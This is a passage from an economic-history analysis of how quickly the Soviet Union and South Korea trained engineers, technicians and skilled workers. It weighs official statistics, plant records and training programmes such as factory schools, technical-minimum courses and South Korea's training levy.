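The number of engineers grew by 40.3% a year from the end of 1928 to the end of 1932, doubling about every two years. From 1932 to 1935 it grew by 10.6% a year, a pace at which doubling would take almost seven years. Growth over the whole seven years averaged 26.7% a year.

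The small-base effect explains less here than it did in Japan, because nearly 100,000 people already held these posts in 1928. After 1932 the average yearly increase fell from 69,800 people to 44,200, because industry was no longer expanding its workforce so fast. The 40% annual growth came from one burst of hiring, nearly all of it in 1930, 1931 and 1932.

As a check, the stock-and-flow equation applied to these columns gives a loss of 4% to 6% of the stock in most years, two or three times the loss rate of American engineers in the 1940s. That is plausible for a count of posts rather than diplomas. In 1930, though, the stock grew by 80,500 while industry took on only 78,200 people, which is impossible even if nobody left. With normal losses included, the discrepancy is several thousand people. Perhaps the statisticians changed which plants they counted. The discrepancy hardly affects the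 four-year rate.

Engineering-technical workers also multiplied faster than the workers they supervised. Large-scale industry had 2.79 million manual workers at the start of 1929 and 5.14 million at the start of 1933, according to Rashin's *Динамика промышленных кадров СССР* ("The Growth of the Soviet Union's Industrial Workforce", 1961). The number of engineering-technical workers per 100 manual workers rose from 3.5 to 7.3 over the same period. The First Five-Year Plan had called for this ratio to double, and the recorded figures met that target.

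### Posts and diplomas

According to Lozin, of the roughly 100,000 technical specialists in the country in 1930, 24,100 had higher education, 27,500 had secondary education and 48,400 were practitioners. So almost half had no relevant schooling even before the largest intakes of 1931 and 1932.

The number of engineers in industry also grew quickly, from 18,000 to 74,000 during the plan, by the figures Vidumsky takes from Fitzpatrick. Over four years that is about 42% a year, the same pace as the whole category. But adding the 60,000 new graduates to the original 18,000 gives 78,000, which allows for only 4,000 engineers who died, retired, went to prison or took jobs outside industry. Railways, building sites and government offices were hiring engineers too. Some of the 74,000 were therefore probably practitioners whose plants called them engineers, which would put the growth rate of graduates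 in industry somewhat below 42%. The new graduates had also taken shortened courses, so their training was not quite equivalent to that of the engineers of 1928.

Over a longer period the growth looks much calmer. The Soviet statistical yearbook of 1972 gives the number of people with higher education working in the economy, whatever their subject:

| | 1928 | 1 January 1941 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
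| Specialists with higher education | 233,000 | 909,000 | 12.0% |
| Specialists with secondary specialised education | 288,000 | 1,492,000 | 14.7% |

The rates assume twelve years between the two counts. If the first count dates from early 1928, the rates are about a percentage point lower. The Soviet Union annexed a good deal of territory in 1939 and 1940, which may account for some of the increase. Even so, the number of graduates grew more than three times as fast as it had between 1913 and 1928, when it rose by less than 4% a year.

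These totals include doctors, teachers and economists. The number of engineers almost certainly grew faster than the average, because technical colleges had received most of the new places. At the end of 1932, 535 of the 832 higher schools were technical colleges. By 1941 engineers were the largest group of graduates at work in the Russian Republic, 190,500 out of 527,600, according to the republic's yearbook for 1962.

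Vidumsky reports Bailes's estimate that the country had about 15,000 engineers in tsarist times and more than 250,000 by the late 1930s, an average increase of 15% a year over some twenty years. The first ten of those years included a civil war and an industrial collapse, so if both estimates are sound, the number of engineers with diplomas grew by more than 15% a year after 1928. That is still far below the 40% rate for people in engineering and technical posts during the First Five-Year Plan. The two rates measure different groups over different periods, and the lower one is the better starting point for estimating how fast a country can educate engineers.

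### Were the official figures too high?

Even the lower rate depends on Soviet statistics. Feldman (2018), in *How many engineers were there in the USSR*, a letter to the editors of a Russian journal, suggests that officials overstated the growth of the educated class, and of engineers above all, because party leaders wanted the new society to look better educated than it was. Feldman points to several sources of error:

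- Reports on engineering-technical staff included practitioners with only primary or unfinished secondary schooling.
- A practitioner filling in a census form would often write "engineer".
- People who had finished a short course claimed a secondary or even a higher education.
- In the 1950s and 1960s senior party figures doubted the calculations, and in closed meetings some spoke of outright falsification by the central statistical office.

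The count of engineering-technical workers certainly includes practitioners, but this does not make it false, because the category was designed to cover them. The mistake is to read it as a count of engineers. The census has a more serious problem. People described their own occupations, as in the American census, and the temptation to exaggerate must have been stronger in the Soviet Union because the state was rewarding workers who became engineers. Remarks at closed meetings raise the suspicion of deliberate falsification but do not show how large the error was. Feldman presents the overstatement as a hypothesis and uses staff records from defence plants in Perm to correct the 1939 census.

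Plant records are the right place to look, because a personnel department had to know who could do what. Those of the Stalingrad Tractor Plant, which Lozin found in the regional archives and in earlier studies, give the staff by education:

| Stalingrad Tractor Plant | 1930 | January 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 38 | 441 |
| Secondary or technician's education | 55 | 552 |
| Practitioners | 33 | 1,901 |
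| Incomplete education or not classified | 5 | 131 |
| All engineering-technical workers | 131 | 3,025 |

The tractor plant's engineering and technical staff grew 23-fold, while its number of graduate engineers grew not quite twelvefold. Graduates fell from 29% of the staff to 15%, and practitioners, who had no formal technical education, rose from a quarter to well over half. The plant was only starting up in 1930 and had priority in hiring young graduates, so its initial share of graduates was unusually high. Its reliance on practitioners in 1941 was not unusual, since they held half the engineering and technical posts at the city's shipyard and more than half at its chemical works. Most of the tractor plant's foremen also lacked technical education (518 out of 614 in 1940).

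These records support Feldman's main point that a large part of the "engineering" workforce had no training as engineers or technicians. They also suggest that not everyone hid this, since the plants recorded practitioners as practitioners and sent the numbers to the regional authorities. Counting all 3,025 engineering-technical workers in a summary table as qualified engineers would overstate the number of qualified engineers by a factor of seven.

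Qualified people were still scarce in 1939, when the party committee in Stalingrad planned to move 100 engineers from other plants to one that was converting to new weapons. Only eight had arrived by March, because the directors refused to let the others go. When managers could find graduates, they used them to replace practitioners. At the chemical works, 38 new specialists arrived in the second half of 1940 and replaced 33 practitioners.

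### The return to broader training

Factory managers complained that the new engineers were "on the level of technicians", and some foreigners who worked with them had similar complaints. Zara Witkin, an American engineer, sat on a technical council in 1932 where none of the engineers could work out what a structure would cost or how much material it needed. John Scott, an American who worked at Magnitogorsk, had a boss named Syemichkin who had graduated that year after a superficial course. Scott thought him badly educated but hard-working, and watched him learn the job well enough to become the plant's assistant chief engineer after the purges of the later 1930s. Both accounts are from memoirs, so we can't tell from them how common such engineers were. Syemichkin's case suggests that some of the missing training took place on the job, at the factory's expense.

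The government itself had decided by then that the colleges had gone too far. A decree of 19 September 1932 ordered new curricula and stricter discipline, and created a national committee for higher technical education. Shulepova, who worked from the committee's archive, follows it as it closed the weakest institutes and merged others back into polytechnics:

| | Autumn 1932 | 1935/36 |
|---|---|---|
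| Higher technical schools | 535 | 282 |
| Students in them | 320,000 | 300,000 |
| Specialities taught | about 900 | 109 |

The committee's own papers date the 900 specialities to before the reform, though Vidumsky dates them to 1936. Nearly half the schools disappeared but student numbers barely fell, so most of the 1928–32 growth in student numbers was real and lasted. Spending per student in the colleges of heavy industry rose from 1,218 roubles in 1932 to 3,210 in 1935, though some of the rise was inflation. Plans to train 80,000 specialists by correspondence during the First Five-Year Plan had failed, largely for lack of teaching materials, and the committee kept only the correspondence colleges that could function.

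Shulepova was a Soviet historian who thought highly of the committee, but even in that account the repairs were slow. The workers and Communists who entered engineering in large numbers in 1930 and 1931 began their studies under the old rules and finished them under the new ones. The first of them were already graduating when the school year began in 1935, and textbooks existed for 36% of the subjects that the colleges taught.

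## How did Soviet factories train millions of new workers?

Engineers were a small part of the workforce the First Five-Year Plan needed. Large-scale Soviet industry employed 3.6 million workers and office staff at the end of 1929 and 6.4 million at the end of 1932, according to the 1936 Soviet handbook. The workforce grew 21% a year, a rate that would double it in a little over three and a half years. Industry took on 3.6 million new people over those three years, as many as it had employed at the start.

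Soviet planners had prepared for far fewer new workers than the factories took on. In 1929 they expected industrial labour to rise from 3.5 million to 4.6 million over five years, according to Kuwabara (1980), *ソ連邦における第1次五ヶ年計画の進展と工場技能学校制度の展開* ("The Progress of the First Five-Year Plan in the Soviet Union and the Development of the Factory School System"). They wanted about 530,000 trained workers out of this, and planned to replace most of the haphazard learning on the job with schools and organised courses.

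Most new workers came from villages or were starting their first job. In 1928/29 about 3.9 million villagers found work outside farming, about 350,000 of them in factories and workshops. The training plan for that year covered 80,000. According to *Training of Skilled Labor in the USSR*, by the Soviet historian Kucherenko, 85–90% of new workers in 1932/33 had never worked before. Rashin counted 770,000 manual workers aged 22 or under at the start of 1930 and 2.12 million three years later, a rise equal to two thirds of the total increase in manual workers.

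Machine-building grew fastest, from 640,000 workers at the start of 1930 to 1.15 million a year later. The Kharkov tractor plant employed about 2,100 people on average in 1931 and 12,800 in 1932, so each person there in 1931 would have had five newcomers to teach.

### Factory apprenticeship schools

The factory apprenticeship school (FZU, from the Russian initials) was the main way to learn a full trade. Factories housed and funded these schools, where teenagers spent two or three years learning a trade along with general subjects. Enrollment in these and similar vocational schools rose from 272,600 in 1928/29 to 975,000 in 1931/32, an increase of 53% a year. The number of schools rose by only 58% over the same period, so the average school more than doubled in size.

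Evidence from the 1920s suggests that the apprenticeship schools taught well. Soviet factories placed manual workers in numbered grades, with higher numbers for more skill. Among some 20,000 working teenagers in the mid-1920s, 62% were in the two lowest grades and 7% were in the fifth or above. Among metalworkers who had just graduated from ten of the schools, just over half were in the fifth or sixth grade and another 11% were in the seventh. The graduates were probably older on average, and metalworkers generally ranked above textile workers, so the schools' teaching doesn't explain the whole gap.

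But many pupils did not want to stay in the factory. In an anonymous questionnaire that Kuwabara describes, 63% of pupils at schools in four industrial cities hoped to go on to college or technical school, and 32% wanted to work in their trade. Many did continue their studies, and more than a third of the students who entered heavy industry's colleges and technical schools in 1932 came from apprenticeship schools. The apprenticeship schools therefore helped supply the growing engineering workforce as well as the shop floor.

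In August 1933 Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the commissar for heavy industry, cut the course to six months. Pupils now spent 80% of their time at the machine and 20% on the theory of their trade, and had to work in production for at least three years afterwards. The shorter course made room for more pupils, but many dropped out. *State Program of Technical Education of Workers in 1936 — 1940* (Feldman, 2025) cites figures from Gosplan, the state planning agency, that put the dropout rate at 75% in 1933 and 50% in 1934.

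Official reports for the 1933/34 school year nevertheless gave pass rates of 99%. Both numbers can be true, because a pass rate leaves out pupils who have already left. The schools were also competing for high marks in a national contest. Kuwabara found that in similar contests a few years earlier, pupils had done weaker classmates' work and helped them with their drawings and exercises.

Two years later the government partly reversed the cut, because six months had proved too short to train someone to look after the new machinery. From August 1935, heavy industry could extend the course to a year and a half for the most complex trades, and to two years in some branches.

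### Learning at the bench

Feldman concludes that most workers in these years trained while working. At the start of 1933, graduates of the apprenticeship schools made up less than a tenth of all industrial workers.

The most common method was apprenticeship to a work brigade or one experienced worker, with the newcomer learning by helping. Under rules of January 1925, apprentices earned a fixed rate until they received a grade and then moved to piecework, while their teachers got extra pay. The training had no standard length or content until the early 1930s and varied by plant. By Kucherenko's count, about 2.5 million people trained this way during the first two five-year plans, compared with about 2 million in the apprenticeship schools. Heavy industry also taught trades to more than 700,000 people through short courses between 1931 and 1933.

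The poet Aleksei Gastev thought he could make short training scientific. Gastev directed the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow, whose researchers began by studying the movements of a worker striking a chisel. Gastev and Petrov (2026), in *The Social Research on Operation at the Central Institute of Labor*, a translation of texts from the period, gives the main elements of the method:

1. Researchers worked out the most economical movements for a basic operation.
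2. They wrote these up as instruction cards. The American engineer Frederick Taylor had made a separate card for each job, but Gastev's cards covered basic movements that recur in many jobs.
3. Trainees practised in a copy of a factory workshop.
4. Special devices at the workstation then adapted this general training to the particular task.

Gastev objected to the word "drill", which people often use to describe his training method. He used the word only for rote repetition, and believed that his trainees learned to combine movements for themselves. His institute trained more than 500,000 workers in 200 trades.

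Gastev wanted this method to replace the apprenticeship schools, which he considered slow, expensive and overloaded with general subjects. The Komsomol (the Communist youth organisation), education officials and many factory managers defended the schools. Kucherenko, a Soviet historian, also defends them, and reports that workers from short training were better at their one operation at first, but that school graduates far surpassed them after a little practice. This account is not neutral, because Kucherenko was defending what became official policy, but it fits the experience with the six-month course.

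Kucherenko also says that brigade apprenticeship usually taught a single narrow operation. If so, about 2.5 million of the 4.5 million people who went through the two kinds of apprenticeship, or 56%, learned only one operation. The share may be higher, since the schools taught much less after 1933.

### Why one operation takes weeks and a trade takes years

Someone who makes one part on one lathe all day has little to learn. Another worker, the setter, has already chosen the tool and the speed. A clamp holds the metal in position, and a gauge shows at once whether the part is the right size. The operator repeats the same few movements hundreds of times in a shift, and so gets a lot of practice in a few weeks.

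An all-round fitter rarely does the same job twice in a row. One day the fitter may read a drawing and decide in what order to cut and file the pieces, and the next day work out why a pump has stopped. A particular fault may come up once in several months, and a bad repair may take weeks to fail. Making trainees work harder does not help much, because they still have to wait for problems to arise.

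Factories that divide work this way still need skilled people, though fewer per machine. The number of turners and fitters in the Soviet economy grew fivefold between 1928 and 1934, while the number of setters grew fifteenfold. One setter can keep the tools correctly placed on several machines, but the operators cannot do this themselves when the setter is away or the factory changes its product.

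### Courses after the shift

In June 1932 the government began requiring workers on complex machinery to learn a "technical minimum", the basic knowledge of how their equipment worked. By the end of 1935, 797,050 workers had passed a state examination in it.

That December the party's Central Committee decided to put every worker in heavy industry through such a course within three or four years, and added two levels above it. The first was for Stakhanovites, workers who far exceeded their output quotas, following the example of the record-breaking coal miner Aleksei Stakhanov. The second was for "masters of socialist labour". Authors wrote 253 textbooks in 70 days.

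| Course | Hours in the 1936 plan | Yearly cost per worker | Planned for 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical minimum | 360 | 60 roubles | 700,000 |
| Stakhanovite course | 160 | 35–40 roubles | 500,000 |
| Masters of socialist labour | 1,400 over two years | 500 roubles | 250,000 |

Feldman studied these courses using the industry's training journal and the archives. By October 1936, just over 200,000 people had completed the technical minimum and taken the examination. Workers were tired after their shifts, and many could not follow the lessons. At the Kharkov tractor plant, managers picked 500 of 1,400 applicants for the masters' course. Only 62% of those had the required four years of schooling, although some of the rest had been through an apprenticeship school. At other large plants, up to half of those on the course had not finished primary school.

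Officials responded by making the courses easier. In autumn 1936 they removed general subjects from the Stakhanovite course and cut its class time from 120 hours to 50. That summer David Petrovsky, who ran training for the heavy industry ministry, had complained that managers were putting workers without the technical minimum in charge of critical machines, and that instructors earned too little. In 1937 the journal's editors denounced him as a wrecker.

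The masters' course was the only one of the three that came close to teaching a whole trade, and its dropout rate fell from 34.8% to 12.6% between 1938 and 1940. But by 1941 only 223,400 people in the whole economy had finished it, while the plan for 1938–42 had been to enrol nearly 1.6 million in heavy industry alone. About half the graduates in Sverdlovsk region soon became foremen, team leaders or shift heads, so the factories lost some of their best-trained manual workers to supervisory jobs.

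Gosplan reported that 15 million people completed some kind of technical training between 1936 and 1940. This total probably includes many workers two or three times, because each level of training led to the next, and Feldman considers the official numbers for the Stakhanovite courses very doubtful. Surviving examination results from one plant, the Elektrostal steelworks, are modest. Of the workers who took an improved version of the Stakhanovite course there, 11% passed with the top mark and another 20% with the second-highest.

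### The state labour reserves

In October 1940 the government began to draft teenagers into training. It set up two-year trade and railway schools for boys of 14 and 15, and six-month factory schools for those of 16 and 17. The state fed, clothed and housed them. The first intake was 602,014, about three quarters of them volunteers (Razinkov, Larionova and Zaglodina, 2025, *Labor Reserves in USSR during 1940s and 1950s*). The state conscripted the other 152,000 and relied mainly on conscription for the rest of the decade, especially for the six-month schools.

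Most pupils in the six-month schools came from villages, while the two-year schools drew about equally from town and country. According to a later Soviet yearbook, the system had 1,551 schools at the end of 1940 and graduated 439,400 workers in 1941. At that rate, it would have matched the apprenticeship schools' output over the first two five-year plans in less than five years, but a large share of its graduates had trained for only six months.

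### What could the new workers do?

Untrained workers arrived faster than the factories could absorb them. In February 1929 the Central Committee wrote to every party organisation about absenteeism, indiscipline and spoiled goods. In October 1930 it passed a resolution against labour turnover, the constant movement of workers between employers.

The 1936 handbook's hiring figures leave out most of this movement because they cover only newcomers to industry and replacements for people who left it through natural causes. They imply that industry lost about 5% of its people a year. When a turner moved from one factory to another, the country lost little, but the first factory lost everything it had spent on the training and had to train someone else. According to Feldman, high turnover was the reason plants were still training thousands of beginners every year in the late 1930s.

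Between 1938 and 1940, Soviet industry lost 5.9 billion roubles on defective products, 4 billion of it in machine-building. In February 1940 the government cut planned spending on worker training by 1.2 billion roubles, and Feldman links the cut to the growing waste. Poor training very likely caused some of the waste, but the cut can explain little of it because most of the losses came before it.

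Kucherenko gives an official figure of 11.5% a year for the average rise in labour productivity from 1928 to 1936, but other official figures imply about half that. Industrial output rose 4.5-fold between 1928 and 1937 in the index that Rashin reproduces, while industrial employment rose 2.7-fold, so output per person rose about 1.7-fold, or 5.8% a year. The series may not cover quite the same enterprises, but the difference is large. The official output index probably exaggerates growth as well. In *Soviet Labor Productivity*, a Western study from the 1950s, Siegel expected the best Western methods to show smaller gains than the Soviet government claimed. Part of any gain also came from new machinery rather than from workers' progress.

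In *Industrial Training in Soviet Russia* (1955), the American economist Walter Galenson surveyed Soviet training since 1921 for the research organisation RAND. A year later, in *Industrial training in the Soviet Union*, he had no doubt that the training had contributed importantly to Soviet growth, but he found its success hard to evaluate because there was nothing to measure it against.

### How fast did the number of skilled workers grow?

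The answer depends heavily on whom we count.

| Group | Period | Growth | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers in large-scale industry | 1929–36 | 2.2-fold | 12.0% |
| Machine-building workers in large-scale industry | 1928–34 | 3.1-fold | 20.6% |
| Turners and fitters | 1928–34 | 5-fold | 31% |
| Setters | 1928–34 | 15-fold | 57% |
| All industrial workers | 1928–40 | 2.7-fold | 8.5% |
| Skilled industrial workers | 1927–41 | 3-fold | 8.2% |

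Growth rates for single trades are the least reliable guide. Setters and welders were rare in 1928, which inflates their growth rates, and a "turner" in 1934 could be someone who had learned one operation the month before.

Some of the growth in large-scale industry came from people who already worked with metal in small workshops. Employment in large machine-building and metal plants rose 3.3-fold between 1927/28 and 1933, or about 26% a year. With small workshops included, it rose 2.3-fold, or about 17% a year, according to figures compiled by NBER, an American economic research institute. The small workshops employed some 217,000 people at the start and only 16,000 at the end.

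The 8.2% in the last row is based on Feldman's estimate that the number of skilled workers tripled. A Gosplan survey of 2.6 million workers in May 1941 classed 42.3% as skilled, and Feldman finds that this share had changed very little since 1927. The number of skilled workers therefore grew about as fast as the industrial workforce as a whole.

Kucherenko gives a much larger rise in the skilled share of workers, from 18.5% in 1925 to 40.5% in 1937, but the 1925 figure can't be used as a starting point for the later one. Kucherenko also reports that the 1926 census found 59.4% of industrial workers to be skilled. The share cannot have tripled in a year, so the 18.5% must come from a stricter definition. Applying the 1925 and 1937 shares to the workforce of large-scale industry would therefore give a misleading result, that the number of skilled workers grew more than sevenfold.

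Even the 8.2% depends on what "skilled" meant. Feldman argues that the requirements for a skilled grade became harder over the period. If so, the rate is too low. But Germany classed 31.9% of its workers as skilled in 1939, and the United States classed 31.3% in 1940, both well below the Soviet share. Germany's industrial workforce was much longer established, so Soviet factories were probably classing workers as skilled whom a German factory would have called semi-skilled.

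## How did South Korea build up its technicians and engineers?

When South Korea began to industrialise in the early 1960s, most of its people could read but very few had learned a technical trade. Its factories belonged mainly to private firms, so the government could not simply promote workers into technical posts as the Soviet Union had. Instead it paid firms to train workers, and when the money ran out it made the larger firms train them or pay a levy. It also built technical schools and limited the number of university places until the end of the 1970s.

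The number of engineering degrees awarded each year almost quadrupled between 1975 and 1990. Training for manual trades grew even faster until 1979, then shrank by almost two thirds in eight years.

### The base left by Japan and American aid

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and Japanese people held most of the technical jobs. Sun (2007), in *Building of Human Resources and the Introduction of Technology*, cites a 1939 register of 6,775 engineers and technicians who had at least finished a vocational school. Of these, 5,720 were Japanese, which leaves about 1,050 others across the whole peninsula. The register excludes people who had learned only on the job. After 1945 the Japanese went home, except for some whom North Korea detained to teach its own people. The South had to manage with the Koreans it had.

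The American military government in the South set up a committee on technical education in December 1945, run by Koreans with technical or administrative experience from the colonial period. The committee chose 48 students and apprentices for training in America, and more than half of them paid their own way. Its first licence examination, which let people with patchy schooling prove what they knew, drew 68 applicants, and 28 of them passed at least one subject. The six-month courses that started in late 1947 were larger, taking 446 people in textiles, who spent one month in class and five in a mill, and 400 in machining, casting and similar trades.

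Between 1955 and 1961 an American aid agency sent 1,868 Koreans abroad for training, 568 of them in mining and manufacturing. This cost $8.1 million, less than half a percent of what the agency spent on South Korea.

Even a few dozen trained engineers could help build and run several plants. While an American contractor was building a fertiliser works at Chungju, the government recruited 65 engineering graduates and sent 26 of them to the United States and 18 to Switzerland. The group later ran the plant without foreign help. Its members also helped build the country's third and fourth fertiliser works, and many moved to other chemical plants.

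By 1961, most engineers and technicians in large firms had trained since liberation. A government survey that year found 3,761 engineers and technicians in firms with more than fifty employees, 62% of whom had less than ten years' experience. In its sample of smaller firms, however, 69% had at least ten years' experience.

### Training laws and the levy

The same year, another survey put the number of skilled workers in industry and services at 279,670. Planners expected the country to need 485,293 by 1966, growth of 11.7% a year, or about 40,000 more workers annually. Ra and Kang (2012), in *Vocational Training System for a Skilled Workforce*, found that the one-year technical courses of the time supplied 480.

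Vocational high schools could not train enough skilled workers. *Government-led Vocational Training System and its Lessons* (Ra, 2012) attributes this to poor course content, missing equipment and incompetent teachers. Seven in ten high school graduates came from academic schools. Employers could take apprentices, but few did. A firm that trains a welder risks losing the welder to a competitor that paid nothing for the training, so firms train fewer people than industry as a whole needs.

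The government began considering a training law in 1961 but did not pass one until 1967, partly because the ministries of commerce and education objected. The law created short, practical courses outside the school system. Practice took up 80% of a one-year course for machine operators, compared with 34% of the three-year course at a technical high school.

At first the state subsidised firms that trained workers. The number of firms taking part rose from 16 in 1967 to 81 in 1971, and the number of trainees rose from 3,890 to 14,303. Then the government stopped paying, and the number of trainees fell to 10,799 in 1972.

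In 1974, the government began requiring firms with 500 or more workers in six sectors to run training. A second law in 1976 lowered the threshold to 300 workers. Each year the government set the number of trainees for each industry, up to a tenth of a firm's workforce, and firms that fell short paid a levy. The levies went into a fund that became the main source of money for public training. Brazil and Colombia had instead started with a levy, which firms could reduce by training people themselves.

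The number of people receiving in-plant training rose from 12,940 in 1974 to 96,820 in 1976. Planned government and industry spending on technical training rose from $98 million in the 1967–71 plan to $693 million in the 1977–81 plan, according to the CIA's *South Korea*.

Firms could use their own foremen as teachers, but the public training centres had to find instructors. From 1972, a central institute founded with United Nations aid graduated 180 instructors a year from a two-year course. Foreign donors and lenders helped to set up 34 public centres between 1968 and 1980, according to *Initial Vocational Education and Training Policy* (2015), from K-Developedia, an online archive on South Korean development. But in 1976, almost two thirds of public trainees were outside these centres, in prisons or in a programme for Koreans leaving jobs with the American military.

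As late as 1987, 61% of the firms' own courses lasted six months or less, which Ra takes to mean that the courses mainly produced semi-skilled workers. The Soviet Union had found six months too short to train workers who had to look after complex machinery.

In-plant training peaked again at 90,992 people in 1979, then fell to 48,406 in 1981 and 14,208 in 1987. South Korea went into recession in 1980, and as families grew richer, more teenagers went to college and fewer applied for trade courses. The rules also discouraged firms from training. A programme counted towards a firm's duty to train only if it met state standards for curriculum, course length, equipment and instructors. By 1986 two thirds of the firms with this duty were paying the levy instead. The government loosened the rules in 1987, basing the duty on a firm's payroll and letting firms count spending on equipment or on training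 existing staff.

### Technical schools and trade certificates

In 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government began a drive to build heavy and chemical industries and put money into technical high schools. Kumoh Technical High School became a specialised mechanical school that year and received far more funding than ordinary technical high schools, according to K-Developedia's *The Korean Model*. In the last six months of the three-year course, boys at the engineering schools spent more than seven hours a day on practical training for a particular industry. The World Bank's *Korea Education Sector Memorandum* reports that technical high schools had 124,000 pupils in 1975.

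The government also trained technicians in five-year institutes, which it created in 1963 by adding two years of college-level courses to the usual three years at nine vocational high schools. There were 23 institutes by 1969. From 1970 the government turned them into two-year junior colleges, which the World Bank described as training "advanced technicians" or "junior engineers". Their graduates had more schooling than ordinary technicians and less than university engineers, so they could be counted as either.

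Workers from all these routes could earn the same certificates. The state began testing trade skills in 1967 and passed a law on technical qualifications in 1973. An employer could then treat a certified welder from a prison workshop and one from a technical high school as equals. Firms could also base pay on certificates instead of seniority or schooling.

The government tried to make manual skill respectable and publicly honoured winners of skills competitions. The Los Angeles Times (1993) profiled a worker named Kim who learned his trade at a vocational institute, joined a Gold Star factory, and three years later won the precision instrument contest at the 1981 Skill Olympics in Atlanta. By 1993 he was in charge of injection moulding at a plant with 12 employees.

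### Research institutes and university places

American money and advice made it possible to found the Korean Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) in 1966. Its job was to help industry choose and adapt foreign technology. According to the United Nations University's *Research and development*, the government used KIST to bring Korean scientists home from abroad, offering them special incentives, secure funding and freedom to run their own research. About ten specialised institutes followed in the 1970s, many of them offshoots. The new institutes were slow to produce results, and until the 1980s they spent most of their effort on setting themselves up.

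In 1971 the government founded the Korea Advanced Institute of Science (KAIS), a postgraduate school of applied science and engineering. Later in the decade it exempted electronics specialists from military service so that they could do research at firms and institutes.

The government spent years keeping universities small. It set a quota of students for each college, and from 1968 it used the quotas to favour science over the liberal arts, according to K-Developedia's *Education and industrialization*. By the late 1970s large firms were short of engineers and managers, and parents wanted degrees for their children. The government raised the limit on new students from 76,000 in 1978 to 182,000 in 1979, though part of the increase came from vocational colleges newly classified as higher education.

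The number of engineering degrees rose in response about four years later. It grew by 39% between 1982 and 1983 alone, according to *S&E first university degrees in selected Western and Asian countries, by field* (Science & Engineering Indicators, 2004). By 1990 South Korea awarded about as many engineering degrees as Germany and 45% as many as the United States, which had roughly six times as many people.

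### How fast did the numbers grow?

| | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | Annual growth, 1970s | Annual growth, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in vocational training | 26,965 | 75,254 | 104,502 | 55,385 | 67,702 | 14.5% | –4.2% |
| of these, trained in firms | 13,483 | 42,667 | 66,213 | 23,876 | 25,690 | 17.3% | –9.0% |
| Junior college students | – | 42,500 | – | – | 323,825 | – | – |
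| Engineering degrees | – | 7,155 | 11,492 | 23,539 | 28,071 | 9.9% (from 1975) | 9.3% |

These figures are flows and enrolments, so they don't directly measure how fast the workforce grew. Vocational training grew by 71% a year between 1967 and 1970, but from a base of 5,392 people in the law's first year. Junior college enrolment grew by 14.5% a year from 1975 to 1990, though the colleges taught many subjects besides technology. Engineering degrees reached 27,612 a year by 1986 and barely rose over the rest of the decade.

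Ra counts 279,670 skilled workers in 1961 but gives no later figure. If they kept a constant share of industrial jobs, as Feldman found in the Soviet Union, their number grew as fast as employment in mining and manufacturing, which rose from 695,000 in 1961 to 3.2 million in 1979, or 8.9% a year. Growth was fastest from 1972 to 1979, at 11.8% a year. Industry added 1.74 million people in those seven years, while the training schemes took in about 595,000. So even if every trainee had gone into mining or manufacturing, about two thirds of the newcomers would have had to learn their jobs some other way.

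The engineers are easier to estimate, because we know the number of degrees for each year from 1975, but we don't know how many graduates there were at the start. If the number of degrees had been growing by 5% a year before 1975, there were about 112,000 graduates, and if by 15%, about 49,000. With the annual loss of 1.7% that Valencia Caicedo and Maloney used for the Americas, there were between 293,000 and 342,000 in 1990. The number of people with engineering degrees therefore grew by roughly 8% to 13% a year over those fifteen years. Emigration would lower the 1990 total, although some graduates who had gone abroad came back.

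The 1990 census found far fewer people working as engineers than the number of graduates would suggest. *Scientists and Engineers in South Korea*, Zaslow's paper for the US Census Bureau, reports four scientists and engineers per 1,000 economically active people. The graduates of 1975 to 1990 alone, after losses, would make about 14 per 1,000. The 21,408 electrical and electronic engineers were 29% of the total, which implies about 74,000 scientists and engineers outside universities.

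Part of the gap is real, because many graduates went into management and others took jobs abroad. Zaslow partly blames the low figure on students who earned degrees at foreign universities and stayed abroad. But the census also seems to have used a narrow category. It recorded no engineer whose education had ended at high school, although practitioners made up two fifths of American engineers in 1940.

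Zaslow reports that 88% of scientists and engineers with a degree had nothing higher than a junior college diploma, which is hard to believe. That would leave about 9,000 people with four-year degrees or better, yet South Korean universities awarded three times that many engineering degrees in 1990 alone. The simplest explanation is that someone mislabelled the education levels, and that many of the "junior college" engineers had ordinary university degrees.

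We can still estimate a growth rate from the census. In 1990, 71% of scientists and engineers were under 35, compared with 49% of the working-age population. If people enter the profession at 23 to 25 and 1.7% leave it each year, that age structure implies growth of 9% to 11% a year. The true rate is lower if many engineers moved into management in their thirties, because the census would then have stopped counting them as engineers.

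Comparing jobs directly gives a slightly lower growth rate of 8.9% a year, from the 6,291 engineers and technicians listed in firms of all sizes in the 1961 survey to 74,000 in 1990. This rate is biased upward because the survey sampled small firms instead of counting them all, and downward because it included technicians.

### Shortages and surplus graduates

The training system sometimes exceeded its targets and sometimes fell short. In the mid-1970s many skilled construction workers left for the building boom in the Middle East, which the planners had not foreseen. Firms at home ran short of skilled workers, and skilled wages rose quickly. The state had paid for some of the training, but the workers were free to work wherever the pay was best.

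Zaslow also mentions a shortage of industrial engineers, who organise production, time the work, and control quality and stocks. The shortage reportedly held back South Korean companies even as universities trained other kinds of engineers.

The complaint had changed by the mid-2000s, when Chang wrote that South Korea produced too many engineering and science graduates, yet companies said they could not find enough qualified ones. Firms recruited from a few famous schools among the country's 108 engineering schools. *Korea's STEM Talent Challenge* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, still finds plenty of graduates but too few who are ready to work in advanced industry. Neither source measures how many graduates ended up in jobs that did not need their degrees. The 1990 census suggests the number was already large, but it doesn't show how many of them had wanted engineering jobs and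 how many were content to be managers.

### Did the state train people before industry needed them?

Many accounts of South Korea's rise credit planning. SABER (2013), a World Bank review of training systems, notes that by the 1960s the president met ministers weekly to discuss workforce strategy. Cheon, in *Skills development strategies and the high road to development*, argues that the state expanded schooling one level at a time, each ahead of the industries that would need it. Primary school became universal in 1960, before industry took off, and higher education enrollment passed 15% of the age group in 1982, before the electronics industry matured. In Cheon's view, this is why the country never had a long, severe skills shortage.

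There is strong evidence that South Korea expanded basic schooling before industry needed it. A literacy campaign had cut illiteracy to 4.1% by 1958, when there were few factories to hire the people it taught. Trade training came later, and each law followed the shortage it was meant to fix. The 1967 act came as the first five-year plan ended, and compulsory training began a year after the heavy industry drive started. Firms then cut their training when the economy slumped, although the law still required it.

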